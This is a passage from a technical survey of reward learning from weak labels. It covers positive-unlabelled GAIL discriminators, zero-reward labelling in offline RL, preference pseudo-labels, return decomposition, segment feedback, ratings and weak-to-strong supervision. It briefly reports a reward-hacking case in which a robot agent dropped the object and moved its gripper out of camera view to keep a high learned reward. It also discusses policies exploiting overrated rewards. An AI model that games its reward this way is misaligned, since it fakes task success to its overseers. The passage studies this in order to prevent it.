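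Imitation learning has a similar problem. Like AIRL, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) rewards the agent for behaviour that a discriminator classifies as the expert's. Early in training, the agent nearly always fails, so the discriminator learns roughly what success looks like. Later the agent often succeeds, but GAIL still labels its successes as negative examples. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the discriminator then relies on irrelevant details such as lighting, and gives the agent little reward however well it does the task.

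With unlimited data, the damage would be modest. If the agent's successes look exactly like the expert's and make up a share $\eta$ of its behaviour, the best discriminator gives each success a score of $1/(1+\eta)$. The score falls from 0.91 when the agent succeeds 10% of the time to 0.5 when it always succeeds, while failures stay at zero. A larger drop has to come from the discriminator memorising the few available demonstrations.

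### The positive-unlabelled risk

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of successes and failures, with a known share $\eta$ of successes. Let $R_P^+$ be the classifier's average loss on successes when the label is "success", and $R_P^-$ its average loss on the same successes if the label were "failure". $R_N^-$ and $R_U^-$ are the average losses for the label "failure" on failed clips and on unlabelled clips. With complete labels, training would minimise

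$$R = \eta R_P^+ + (1-\eta) R_N^-$$

Nobody has labelled any failures, so an engineer can't compute $R_N^-$ directly. But the unlabelled data contain successes and failures in known proportions, which means that

$$R_U^- = \eta R_P^- + (1-\eta) R_N^-$$

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives

$$R = \eta R_P^+ + \left[R_U^- - \eta R_P^-\right]$$

The term in brackets is the failures' contribution to the risk. Suppose the success share is 0.3, the unlabelled loss $R_U^-$ is 0.5 and the positive loss $R_P^-$ is 1.2. The failures then contribute 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.14. Dividing this by their share of 0.7 gives their average loss, 0.2, without identifying any of them. With the usual logarithmic loss, a classifier that scores successes at about 0.70 and failures at about 0.18 would produce these values.

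If the engineer assumes a share of 0.5 instead, the term becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.10, even though the loss it estimates can't be negative. Memorisation can also make the term negative. If a network gives the labelled successes a score of 0.99, $R_P^-$ rises to 4.6, and the formula subtracts 1.38 even with the correct share of 0.3. The network can therefore keep reducing the estimated risk just by giving more extreme scores to the clips it was trained on.

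*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), which Sugiyama co-wrote, prevents this by clipping the term at zero:

$$\tilde R = \eta R_P^+ + \max\left(0,\; R_U^- - \eta R_P^-\right)$$

The −0.10 then counts as 0. Xu and Denil's version allows a small negative value, since the term can fall below zero by chance in a small batch. If the term falls further, their algorithm takes a step that raises it, which reverses some of the memorisation.

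### Positive-unlabelled rewards for robots

Xu and Denil introduced this approach to reward learning and used it in two ways. The first trains GAIL's discriminator with demonstrations as positive examples and the agent's own experience as unlabelled data. They tested it on a simulated walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack two cubes. They used 50 to 200 demonstrations per task and ran each method five times.

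All versions did well on the walker. On the lifting task, plain GAIL failed. GAIL with heavy image augmentation worked, but the positive-unlabelled version learned faster and came close to the expert's performance. On stacking, the positive-unlabelled version did much better than the others but fell short of the best possible performance. As the argument implies, GAIL's discriminator kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on but gave lower and lower scores to ones it had not seen, while the positive-unlabelled discriminator recognised both.

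The second use is to filter the predictions of an ordinary reward model, which may be far too high in unfamiliar states. The reward model's training states are positive examples of where it is reliable, and the agent's experience is again the unlabelled mixture. The agent receives the predicted reward where the discriminator's score exceeds 0.5, and no reward elsewhere.

On the lifting task, an agent without the filter learned to drop the object and move its gripper out of the camera's view, where the reward model still gave a high score. With the filter, the reward disappeared as soon as the gripper left the view, and the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Using the lowest score from several reward models did not achieve this. However, the filter may also withhold reward when the agent finds a good new way of doing the task that looks unlike anything in the labelled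 data.

### Knowing the success share

Xu and Denil found the share by trial and error, and 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. The discriminator classified everything as a failure at lower values and as a success at higher ones. The two kept the share fixed during training, although they note that the true share rises as the agent improves.

If the formula uses a fixed share $\eta'$ when the true share is $\eta$, the best classifier gives a success that doesn't resemble any failure a score of $\eta'/\eta$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\eta' = 0.5$, the score starts to fall once half of the agent's behaviour succeeds. It reaches 0.67 when three quarters succeeds and 0.5 when all of it does, the same final value as GAIL's discriminator. The agent's stored experience includes its early failures, which slows the decline. Even so, the method's advantage in these experiments probably came more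 from limiting memorisation than from assuming the right share.

Estimating the share of successes among the unlabelled clips requires a further assumption. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that an example may lack a label because it is negative or because it is a positive that nobody labelled. Suppose 40% of the unlabelled clips look just like the labelled successes. The success share could be 40%, or it could be 25%, with the other 15% being failures that left crumbs too small for the camera to see. To estimate the share, we have to rule out the second possibility, for example by assuming that some successes look different from every failure.

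### Whether the labelled successes are typical

The derivation also treats the labelled successes as representative of all successes. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives the standard condition, "selected completely at random", under which every positive example is equally likely to be labelled. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled examples are often those that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

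If the robot's owner mainly labels tables that started with only a few crumbs, the classifier will be more confident about those clips than about successes in general. Treating those clips as failures might give a loss of 2.0, compared with 1.2 for all successes. The failure term is then 0.5 − 0.3 × 2.0 = −0.10, even though the assumed share of successes, 0.3, is correct. An engineer who sees the negative value might lower the share, which would make the classifier reject even more hard successes. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for selection bias improved classifiers even when the researchers did not know how the labels had been selected.

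Expert demonstrations are rarely typical of an agent's successes, since the agent may do the same task clumsily or by a different method. Xu and Denil tested a related mismatch by using irrelevant objects with different shapes in the demonstrations than in training. The positive-unlabelled methods still beat their ordinary counterparts. However, the test changed only the surroundings, not how the arm lifted the object.

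Both assumptions are easier to meet when the missing label is which environment the data came from. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Domain-Unlabeled Data*, Nishimori, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. Their datasets had a reward for every step but mixed steps from simulated robots with different dynamics. Of one million steps, 30% came from the target robot, but only 10,000 were labelled as such. A positive-unlabelled classifier used each step's state, action and next state to pick out other steps that matched the target's dynamics. The policy then trained on these and the labelled steps.

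These are average scores over ten runs, for data from fairly skilled policies:

| Target robot and source of the other data | Labelled steps only | All steps | Steps the classifier picked | All target steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, different body mass | 28.6 | 45.7 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Walker, different body mass | 9.3 | 88.5 | 108.2 | 108.5 |
| HalfCheetah, different body mass | 17.6 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 86.9 |
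| HalfCheetah, data from the walker | 18.4 | 54.0 | 80.2 | 84.7 |

The classifier was over 98% accurate in every test with changed body mass, so filtering usually did about as well as knowing the source of every step. On HalfCheetah with a small shift, using all the steps without filtering worked at least as well, presumably because steps from a slightly heavier robot are still informative. Nishimori and colleagues estimated the share instead of guessing it. Their labelled steps were also a random sample of the target data, so they were typical of it. A company that had tested only the robots in one warehouse could not assume its labelled steps were typical.

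### When zero is a good enough label

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) got good results by treating every step of the unlabelled episodes as a failure, which the argument so far warns against, even though some of those episodes had succeeded. They had about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four simulated robot-arm tasks and used half of them for reward learning. In 16 to 47 successful episodes per task, they labelled every step by whether the task was solved yet. Policies trained on the resulting reward came close to those trained on the true reward, and eight times as many labels made little difference. A reward model trained only on the labelled episodes did much worse on most tasks.

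The step labels probably explain why this worked. Each labelled episode contains steps from before and after the task was solved, so a classifier that relied on the lighting would mislabel many of them. However, Konyushkova and colleagues labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between classifiers. The label count excludes these episodes, which outnumber those used for training.

The choice of policy algorithm also mattered. The main algorithm mostly copies actions from the data and uses the reward only to decide which ones to copy. D4PG, which does not imitate in this way, learned nothing useful from a learned reward, although it reached reasonable scores on two of the tasks with the true reward.

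The usual approach is to estimate a reward from the labelled steps and use it to fill in the others, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does in its theoretical analysis. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used no reward model and instead gave every unlabelled step the lowest reward possible in the task, which they set to zero. In one of their diagnostic tests, about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded, so most of these labels were wrong.

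On a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, giving the unlabelled data a reward of zero scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for the labelled data alone and 83.1 with true rewards throughout. Filling in predicted rewards scored 0.0, as did two methods that trained a success classifier with the unlabelled data as negative examples. Incorrect zeros therefore did little harm when the policy algorithm used them directly as rewards, but training a classifier on them led to failure.

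If unlabelled steps are given a reward of zero and every kind of step is equally likely to have a label, the zeros shrink all average rewards by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change. Uneven labelling can change which action looks best. Suppose an action worth 1 is labelled 5% of the time and an action worth 0.4 is labelled 50% of the time. Their average rewards become 0.05 and 0.2, so the worse action looks better.

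Unlabelled data also show how the environment works. In a maze where only reaching the goal earns a reward, the steps on the way really do earn zero. If unlabelled data show how to reach the start of a demonstrated route, the agent can join the two, and the value of the goal spreads back along the whole path. The extra data matter most in long tasks. In Yu, Kumar and colleagues' bound, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while the error from wrong rewards grows only in proportion to it.

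Finally, a zero reward can only be too low, so an agent may overlook a good action but has no falsely high reward to exploit. A learned reward is sometimes too high, and training steers the policy towards the actions it overrates.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues varied the quality of the data on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. These are five of their seven combinations, with average scores over ten runs:

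| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Zero reward | Zero reward, selected steps | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Expert data helped greatly even with wrong rewards, because offline algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour in their data. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, zero rewards lowered the score by 19 points while true rewards raised it by 10, so the zeros caused the loss. Yu, Kumar and colleagues also list expert labelled data with medium unlabelled data as a case where zeros help, but their figures show a loss of 12 points. The loss was the same with true rewards, so the extra data caused it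 rather than the zeros. Keeping only the unlabelled steps whose estimated value was high compared with the labelled steps reversed both losses.

Zero rewards are therefore most promising for long tasks with a simple success reward, when unlabelled data is plentiful and the behaviour in it is either good or covers much that the labelled data misses. They are less suited to tasks with penalties. If breaking a plate has a reward of −10, labelling the unlabelled data with zeros hides every breakage in it. Using the true minimum of −10 would avoid that, but would also penalise every ordinary step as if it were a breakage.

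The evidence is mixed even for simple success rewards. Konyushkova and colleagues tried a related scheme with no reward model, which gave a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to the rest. It worked well on one task but did worse than plain imitation on two others.

### Pseudo-labels for preferences

Assigning the lowest reward by default does not work for an unlabelled pair of clips, because the label must identify which clip is better. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), developed for robot tasks, uses the reward model's own prediction as a pseudo-label. It takes pairs of clips from the agent's stored experience and keeps a prediction only if its probability exceeds a threshold of 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these thresholds require score gaps of at least 4.6 and 6.9.

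Training on a prediction this confident changes the model little, because the correction is at most 0.01. SURF gets more out of each pair by cropping both clips to the same random length, starting at random points, and training on the shortened clips with the original label. If cropping reduces the gap from 5 to 1, the correction rises from 0.007 to 0.27. On the walker, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped separately and worked best together. Cropping assumes that the original preference still holds for the shortened clips. If a robot drops a plate in the last half-second, a clip cropped to end earlier is still labelled "worse" even though it doesn't show the drop.

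Park and colleagues added SURF to an existing algorithm called PEBBLE and compared the two on six Meta-World tasks with equal numbers of labels. SURF improved the results on all six, and on four it did as well as training on the true reward. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest. On the window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons, while an earlier paper had reported 2,500 for PEBBLE. At three to five seconds per comparison, that saves a person roughly two to three hours.

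These savings were measured under favourable conditions. A program supplied the preferences from the true reward, without error. Park and colleagues also used different thresholds for different tasks, including 0.999 for the window task. On the walker, a threshold of 0.95 did noticeably worse than higher ones, and an engineer without access to the true reward would need extra labels to learn this.

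### Confidence that tracks correctness

A confidence threshold removes wrong pseudo-labels only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The earlier reward model for goldfish poems had learned from pairs of mostly short poems to add 2.2 points per line. Given poems of 9 and 12 lines, it assigns a 99.9% probability to the longer one being better, although readers prefer the shorter one. This pseudo-label passes the 0.99 threshold, and training on it makes the mistake harder to correct.

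*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that wrong labels on just 10% of comparisons can badly reduce performance. It also warns that mistakes in selecting labels accumulate, because each one affects the model that makes the next selection. Checking the labels by hand takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of pseudo-labels are wrong, a person would have to check about 300 at random without finding an error, while SURF needed only 400 labels for the whole window task.

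Konyushkova and colleagues reduce the risk of self-confirmation by splitting their data in two and training a classifier on each half. Each classifier then labels the other half, and new classifiers train on those labels. Repeating this over several rounds made results depend less on the initial settings. The split prevents a classifier from repeating labels it has memorised, but if both halves contain mostly short poems, both classifiers will still score longer ones higher.

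In *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems*, da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2024) used pseudo-labels to train a reward model for language. The task was to extract a cause and its effect from a text, and people had judged whether each extraction was valid. They trained a small classifier on some of these judgements and used it to label the remaining extractions as valid or invalid. They kept the most confident 75% of labels in each class, then trained a new classifier of the same kind on the human labels and the retained pseudo-labels. Selecting within each class prevents the easier class from dominating the pseudo-labels, but the 75% cutoff is far more lenient than SURF's threshold.

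The new classifier then served as the reward for PPO. With half of the human labels plus pseudo-labels, 68.9% of the policy's extractions were valid, compared with 68.3% with all the human labels and 64.4% before reinforcement learning. However, the classifier trained on all the human labels determined which extractions counted as valid, and it was also the reward model in the full-label run. The half-label policy therefore outscored the full-label policy on the reward that the full-label policy was trained to maximize, which suggests that a gap of half a point is noise.

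It is also unclear whether the pseudo-labels helped, because Da Silva and colleagues do not report a policy trained with half of the human labels and no pseudo-labels. They did find that a classifier trained on fewer labels agreed with people almost as often, so half of the labels may have been enough on their own.

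## Learning step rewards from coarse scores

Someone who watches the table-cleaning robot for ten minutes may give the whole run a single score, although the robot took hundreds of actions. Such scores are coarse in time, whether they cover a whole run (an episode score) or one stretch of it (a segment score). Researchers also call a stretch of consecutive steps that share one reward a bag. Labels can also be coarse in value, such as a rating ("bad", "neutral" or "good"), an ordinal preference ("slightly better") or an interval ("between 2 and 4 points"). Reinforcement learning works best with a reward at every step, so the reward model has to infer which steps led to the score.

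### One total, many explanations

Suppose the robot wipes up one patch of crumbs, puts away one plate and gets a score of 10. Rewards of 4 for the wipe and 6 for the plate would explain the score, but so would 7 and 3. The difference matters when the robot can choose between the two tasks. If it has time for two actions and the true rewards are 4 and 6, putting away two plates earns 12. A robot trained with rewards of 7 and 3 would instead wipe two patches, which earns only 8.

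A second run with two wipes and one plate, scored 14, settles the question. It has one more wipe than the first run and the same number of plates, so a wipe must be worth 4 and a plate 6. The second run helps only because it mixes the actions in different proportions. A run with two wipes and two plates would score 20 under both explanations.

In general, each score gives one equation. If run $i$ has total $R_i$ and contains action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n_i(s,a)$ times, then

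$$R_i = \sum_{s,a} n_i(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

If the totals contain no errors, the rewards are determined once there are as many independent equations as unknown rewards. But a robot with cameras hardly ever sees the same state twice, so a network has to generalise between similar steps, and its inductive biases determine which of the many possible sets of rewards it learns.

### Return decomposition

Return decomposition splits an episode's total reward into step rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave it a theoretical basis in *RUDDER* (2018). They prove that moving all of an episode's reward to the final step leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided the state also records the reward accumulated so far. Any redistribution that keeps every episode's total the same also preserves the optimal policies, so an engineer can choose one that makes learning fast.

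RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict the final score from the steps so far, then rewards each step with the change in the prediction. If the predicted score is 2 at the start, rises to 7 when the robot picks up the last plate and reaches 10 when it closes the cupboard, those two steps get rewards of 5 and 3. The method is related to potential-based shaping, with the prediction as the potential.

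Randomised return decomposition, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2021, samples some of the steps in a long episode instead of processing them all. It adds up their predicted rewards and scales the total to the length of the episode. For a 1,000-step episode, it might add up 50 predictions and multiply by 20. This biases the predictions towards equal rewards. In the first run above, if the predictions are the correct 4 and 6, sampling one of the two steps and doubling it gives an estimate of 8 or 12, for an average squared error of 4, while incorrect predictions of 5 and 5 give no error.

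### Rewards for bags of steps

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, cover everything between a reward at each step and a single reward at the end of an episode. They divide each episode into bags of steps and give each bag one reward. They prove that if the step rewards in every bag add up to the bag's reward, the step rewards and bag rewards have the same optimal policies. This is because both have the same total over an episode, so every policy has the same expected return under either. But the step rewards have to add up correctly for the bags that new policies will produce as well as for those in the training data.

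The Reward Bag Transformer first reads the states and actions in order. An attention layer then predicts each step's reward from the whole sequence, including later steps, because a step's contribution may depend on what follows. The main loss is the squared difference between a bag's reward and the sum of its steps' predicted rewards. A second loss trains the model to predict the next state, which makes it learn how the environment works. Training alternates between updating the reward model, relabelling the stored experience and improving the policy.

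In the hardest test, bags were 100 to 200 steps long and could overlap or leave gaps of up to 40 steps. These are average scores over six runs:

| Robot | Bag rewards used directly | Equal shares | Randomised return decomposition | Reward Bag Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −3 | 369 | 1,324 | 5,168 |
| Hopper | 329 | 3,296 | 1,102 | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 44 | 9,158 | 4,199 | 10,837 |
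| Walker | 176 | 4,179 | 331 | 5,202 |

The robots learned almost nothing when trained directly on the bag rewards, with zero for all other steps. Giving every step an equal share of its bag's reward reached 80% to 94% of the transformer's score on three of the robots, so working out which steps mattered was essential only for the ant. Randomised return decomposition was sensitive to the layout of the bags. On the walker, it scored 3,537 when bags were 25 to 200 steps long with smaller gaps and overlaps, but only 331 with the layout used here.

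The theorem doesn't cover bags that overlap or leave gaps, because adding up their scores would count some steps twice and omit others. The learned step rewards avoid this problem because the loss fits each bag separately and the policy counts each step once.

Removing the attention layer greatly lowered scores, particularly for the ant and HalfCheetah, and removing both it and the next-state prediction lowered them most. Xiao and Yu, in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, use a different method for the same goal. They treat the reward function as a draw from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which related states and actions have related rewards, so evidence about one step also informs the estimates for others.

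### Scores that are not sums

People may not score a run by adding up its moments. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, cite psychological research in which people gave disproportionate weight to the most striking parts of an experience. Their model, CoDeTr, therefore learns a weight for each step as well as a reward:

$$\hat R = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The weights depend on the whole sequence and add up to its length, so weights of 1 throughout give the ordinary sum.

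One of their test scores emphasises the best steps by multiplying each step's reward by a weight proportional to $e^{\beta r_t}$. Consider sequences of four steps, each either ordinary (reward 1) or excellent (reward 5), with $\beta = 1$. Four ordinary steps score 4, four excellent steps score 20, and one excellent step with three ordinary ones scores 19.2. A simple sum of fixed step rewards cannot fit all three scores, because fitting the first two would give the mixed sequence a score of 8.

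They tested this score and two others on five simulated tasks, with sequences of 5 to 500 steps and three runs per setting. CoDeTr did better than the earlier methods in most environments. On the ant task, its weights stayed near 1 when the scores were plain sums of the step rewards, and peaked at the most rewarding steps when the scores emphasised those steps.

CoDeTr beat the earlier methods even in a test where the score was the sum of the squared step rewards, with their signs kept. The earlier methods could in principle have learned this score exactly, because it is still a simple sum, just of a different step reward. CoDeTr's advantage in that test must therefore come from something other than dropping the assumption of a simple sum, such as its architecture. A program computed the scores in every test, so the experiments also don't show whether the weights would match a person's judgement.

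### How many segments to score

A person could score the robot's ten-minute run once, or score each minute separately, which takes more work. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki et al., 2025) examines how much faster an agent learns with the extra scores. It divides an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and measures regret, defined as the total return the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with always following the best policy. How much the extra scores help depends on the kind of feedback.

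With binary feedback, each segment gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The chance of a thumbs up is $\sigma(R)$, where $R$ is the segment's total reward and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step reward, the regret bound contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence. The cause is that $\sigma$ is almost flat for large totals. If one policy earns 0.1 per step and another 0.08, their totals over 100 steps are 10 and 8, and both get a thumbs up nearly every time:

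| Segments per episode | Thumbs up, better policy | Thumbs up, worse policy | Episodes needed to tell them apart, relative to 10 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 99.966% | 190 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 1 |
| 100 | 52.5% | 52.0% | 8 |

With ten segments, the totals fall to 1 and 0.8, where $\sigma$ is steep. With 100 segments, the labels are close to coin flips, and having more of them doesn't make up for the noise. The lower bound similarly falls and then rises as the number of segments grows, because it multiplies the exponential by $\sqrt m$. Ignoring a small correction, it is lowest when a segment's maximum total reward is about 1, so dividing segments further brings no more exponential gains.

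Asking annotators to compare episodes can also keep the labels informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who sees whole episodes from both policies prefers the better one with probability $\sigma(10 - 8)$, or 88%.

With sum feedback, the agent receives each segment's total reward plus noise, and the regret bound hardly depends on $m$. Du and colleagues explain that the agent only needs to estimate the total reward of whole episodes. More segments provide more observations, but each covers fewer steps and gives less information about the episode, and the two effects cancel. If every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the total for 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10, whether the agent receives that total as one number or as 100 separate rewards.

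This depends on where the noise comes from. A person may be just as likely to be off by a point when scoring one minute of video as when scoring ten. The sum of ten separate one-minute scores would then be noisier than a single ten-minute score, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points instead of 1.

Du and colleagues checked both results in small simulated problems with 100 steps per episode, using 20 runs. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose under binary feedback, but under sum feedback it stayed almost level, decreasing slightly when there were many segments.

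The second result seems to conflict with the experiments on bagged rewards, where most methods got worse as bags grew longer even though the rewards were sums. The theory assumes an algorithm that explores systematically and estimates a separate reward for each state-action pair, and the sum-feedback problem had only 15 pairs. A neural network has to find the relevant steps among thousands of unfamiliar ones, which is easier with shorter bags. The result therefore doesn't show that one total per episode is enough to train a robot.

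*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to large or continuous state spaces by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. The contrast between the two kinds of feedback remains. For sum feedback with known transitions, the upper and lower bounds are both proportional to $d\sqrt{HK}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so neither depends on the number of segments.

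They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode under binary feedback, and equal segments gave the best bound. The penalty for a segment grows exponentially with its length, so lengthening one segment raises the total penalty more than shortening the other lowers it. For 100 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.1$, cutting after step 80 instead of step 50 makes the relevant sum of penalties about ten times as large. However, the analysis assumes that people judge all segments equally well. Du and colleagues suggest letting annotators judge driving manoeuvres such as passing through an intersection or parking, and people may well judge a complete manoeuvre more reliably than half of one.

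### Ratings and graded comparisons

A thumbs up is a two-level rating, and ratings with more levels can carry more information. A five-level rating provides at most 2.3 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a binary comparison. A set of ratings also implies many comparisons. If someone rates 30 clips on a three-level scale and puts ten at each level, the ratings order 300 pairs. Unlike comparisons, ratings also have an absolute meaning. A person can rate two clips "bad", but in a comparison can only call them equal.

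In 2024, White and colleagues introduced the first method for learning from such ratings. It treats the ratings as classes with fixed boundaries. The method scales the predicted returns to lie between 0 and 1 and might count anything below 0.33 as "bad". Its loss also pulls the predicted returns of all clips in a class towards the middle of that class. If the annotator rated two runs "bad", one in which the robot missed a few crumbs and one in which it broke every plate, the predicted returns of both would move towards 0.17.

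Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, need no boundaries. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each class, predicts the returns, ranks them and compares the ranks with the ratings:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\hat R_i - c_i\big)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is a clip's rating, counted from 0, and $\hat R_i$ is its predicted rank. If three clips are rated 1, 2 and 0 and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they give a network no gradient to learn from. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the predictions.

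Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward minimises this loss exactly when it places every clip above all clips with lower ratings. They assume that annotators never make mistakes and that the reward model can represent the reward the annotators have in mind. The older loss can exclude the true reward. On simulated robots, with simulated and human ratings, R4 matched or outperformed earlier methods based on ratings or comparisons. In the human study, which covered two tasks, R4 did better than the older rating method even though participants differed considerably from each other. Participants reported that rating took little mental effort.

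Even perfect ratings don't show how far apart the classes are in value. A bad run might be worth 0, a neutral one 1 and a good one 10, or they might be worth 0, 9 and 10. Suppose the robot can carry all the plates at once, which ends well half the time and badly otherwise, or make several trips, which always gives a neutral result. Carrying them all at once averages 5 in both cases, which is better than making several trips if a neutral run is worth 1, but worse if it is worth 9. The best policy therefore depends on the value of a neutral run, which the ratings don't specify.

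Graded comparisons provide some of this information. An annotator can say that one clip is "slightly better" or "much better", and the engineer can translate the grades into probabilities $z$, such as 0.7 and 0.95. Training then minimises

$$L = -z \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-z)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85 for "slightly better", 2.9 for "much better" and 0 for a tie. To estimate from binary labels that people prefer A about 70% of the time, with a standard error of five percentage points, takes roughly 84 labels. One "slightly better" label gives the same information if the annotator's "slightly" really corresponds to a 70% preference. Kharyal and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which graded comparisons outperformed binary ones, and note that Liu and others have since used ordinal feedback to train reward models for language.

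### Interval labels

An annotator who is unsure of an exact score may still be able to give a range. For an interval from $l$ to $u$, a suitable loss penalises only predictions outside it:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; l - \hat R,\; \hat R - u\big)^2$$

With an interval of 2 to 4, a predicted total of 3 has no loss, while a prediction of 5.5 has a loss of 2.25. Training towards the midpoint instead would treat the annotator's score as more precise than it is.

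Several wide intervals can narrow down a reward if they cover overlapping behaviour. If a wipe and a plate together are worth 3 to 5 points, and two wipes and a plate are worth 6 to 7, one wipe must be worth between 1 and 4. Within that range the loss is zero, so the learned value depends on the network's initial weights and its other training data. A policy will then favour actions whose learned value happens to be near the top of the range. An interval still limits how far the reward model can overrate the behaviour it covers, provided that the interval contains the true value.

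### Replacing the sum in the policy's objective

The methods so far change how a reward model explains a score, but the policy still maximises a sum of step rewards. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the policy's objective without changing the step rewards. In drug discovery, for example, only the best compound in a search may matter. In finance, investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by the standard deviation of returns and so penalises volatility.

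Consider an agent that can follow one of three plans, each with three steps and no discounting:

| Plan | Step rewards | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 2 | **12** | 8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B | 0, 9, 0 | 9 | **9** | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 3, 4, 3 | 10 | 4 | **3** | **7.1** |

For the same environment and step rewards, plan A is best by the sum, plan B by the maximum, and plan C by both the minimum and the Sharpe ratio.

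Standard algorithms use the Bellman equation, $v(s) = r + \gamma\, v(s')$, to calculate a discounted sum one reward at a time. Many other objectives can be calculated in the same way. For a discounted maximum, the update becomes

$$v(s) = \max\big(r,\; \gamma\, v(s')\big)$$

An average can be computed by keeping a running count and a running sum, then dividing the sum by the count. The Sharpe ratio also requires a measure of spread. Tang and colleagues built such running updates into three standard algorithms, Q-learning, PPO and TD3, and report that these optimised a wide range of objectives, including one in a portfolio task.

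Random rewards need careful handling when the goal is to maximise the best result. Suppose an agent can either run two tests, each yielding 10 or 0 with equal probability, or take a guaranteed 6. The better result from the two tests averages 7.5, so the agent should run them. An early method from 2006 used the maximum of the expected rewards, which is only 5 for the tests, so it would have chosen the 6.

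The Sharpe ratio is also difficult to optimise because the best way to continue can depend on the rewards so far. On their own, rewards of 2 and 3 have a higher ratio (5) than rewards of 4 and 8 (3). But after a first reward of 6, continuing with 2 and 3 gives a total ratio of 2.2, while continuing with 4 and 8 gives 3.7. An algorithm that always picks the continuation with the highest ratio, ignoring earlier rewards, can therefore miss the best plan.

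These objectives also require learned rewards to be more accurate at individual steps. Return decomposition guarantees only that the totals are right, which is enough when the policy maximises a sum. If a reward model spreads plan B's rewards evenly, as 3, 3 and 3, the sum is still 9, but the maximum falls from 9 to 3 and plan B goes from best to worst. Optimising a maximum or a Sharpe ratio therefore requires evidence about individual steps, for instance from short, overlapping segments.

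## Training a strong reward model on a weak supervisor's labels

The remaining kind of weak label comes from a supervisor that knows less than the model it trains. Suppose a small vision model grades the table-cleaning robot's clips, and an engineer uses those grades to train a much larger reward model. This combines transfer learning with weak supervision, because the large model uses knowledge from pretraining and the small one supplies imperfect labels. It could work if the large model already represents what a clean table looks like, because the labels would then only have to identify that concept, which they might do even if many of them are wrong.

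### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. It uses three models. The supervisor is a small pretrained model that learns the task from correct labels and then labels new examples. The student is a larger model that trains only on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels. The share of the performance gap recovered is

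$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

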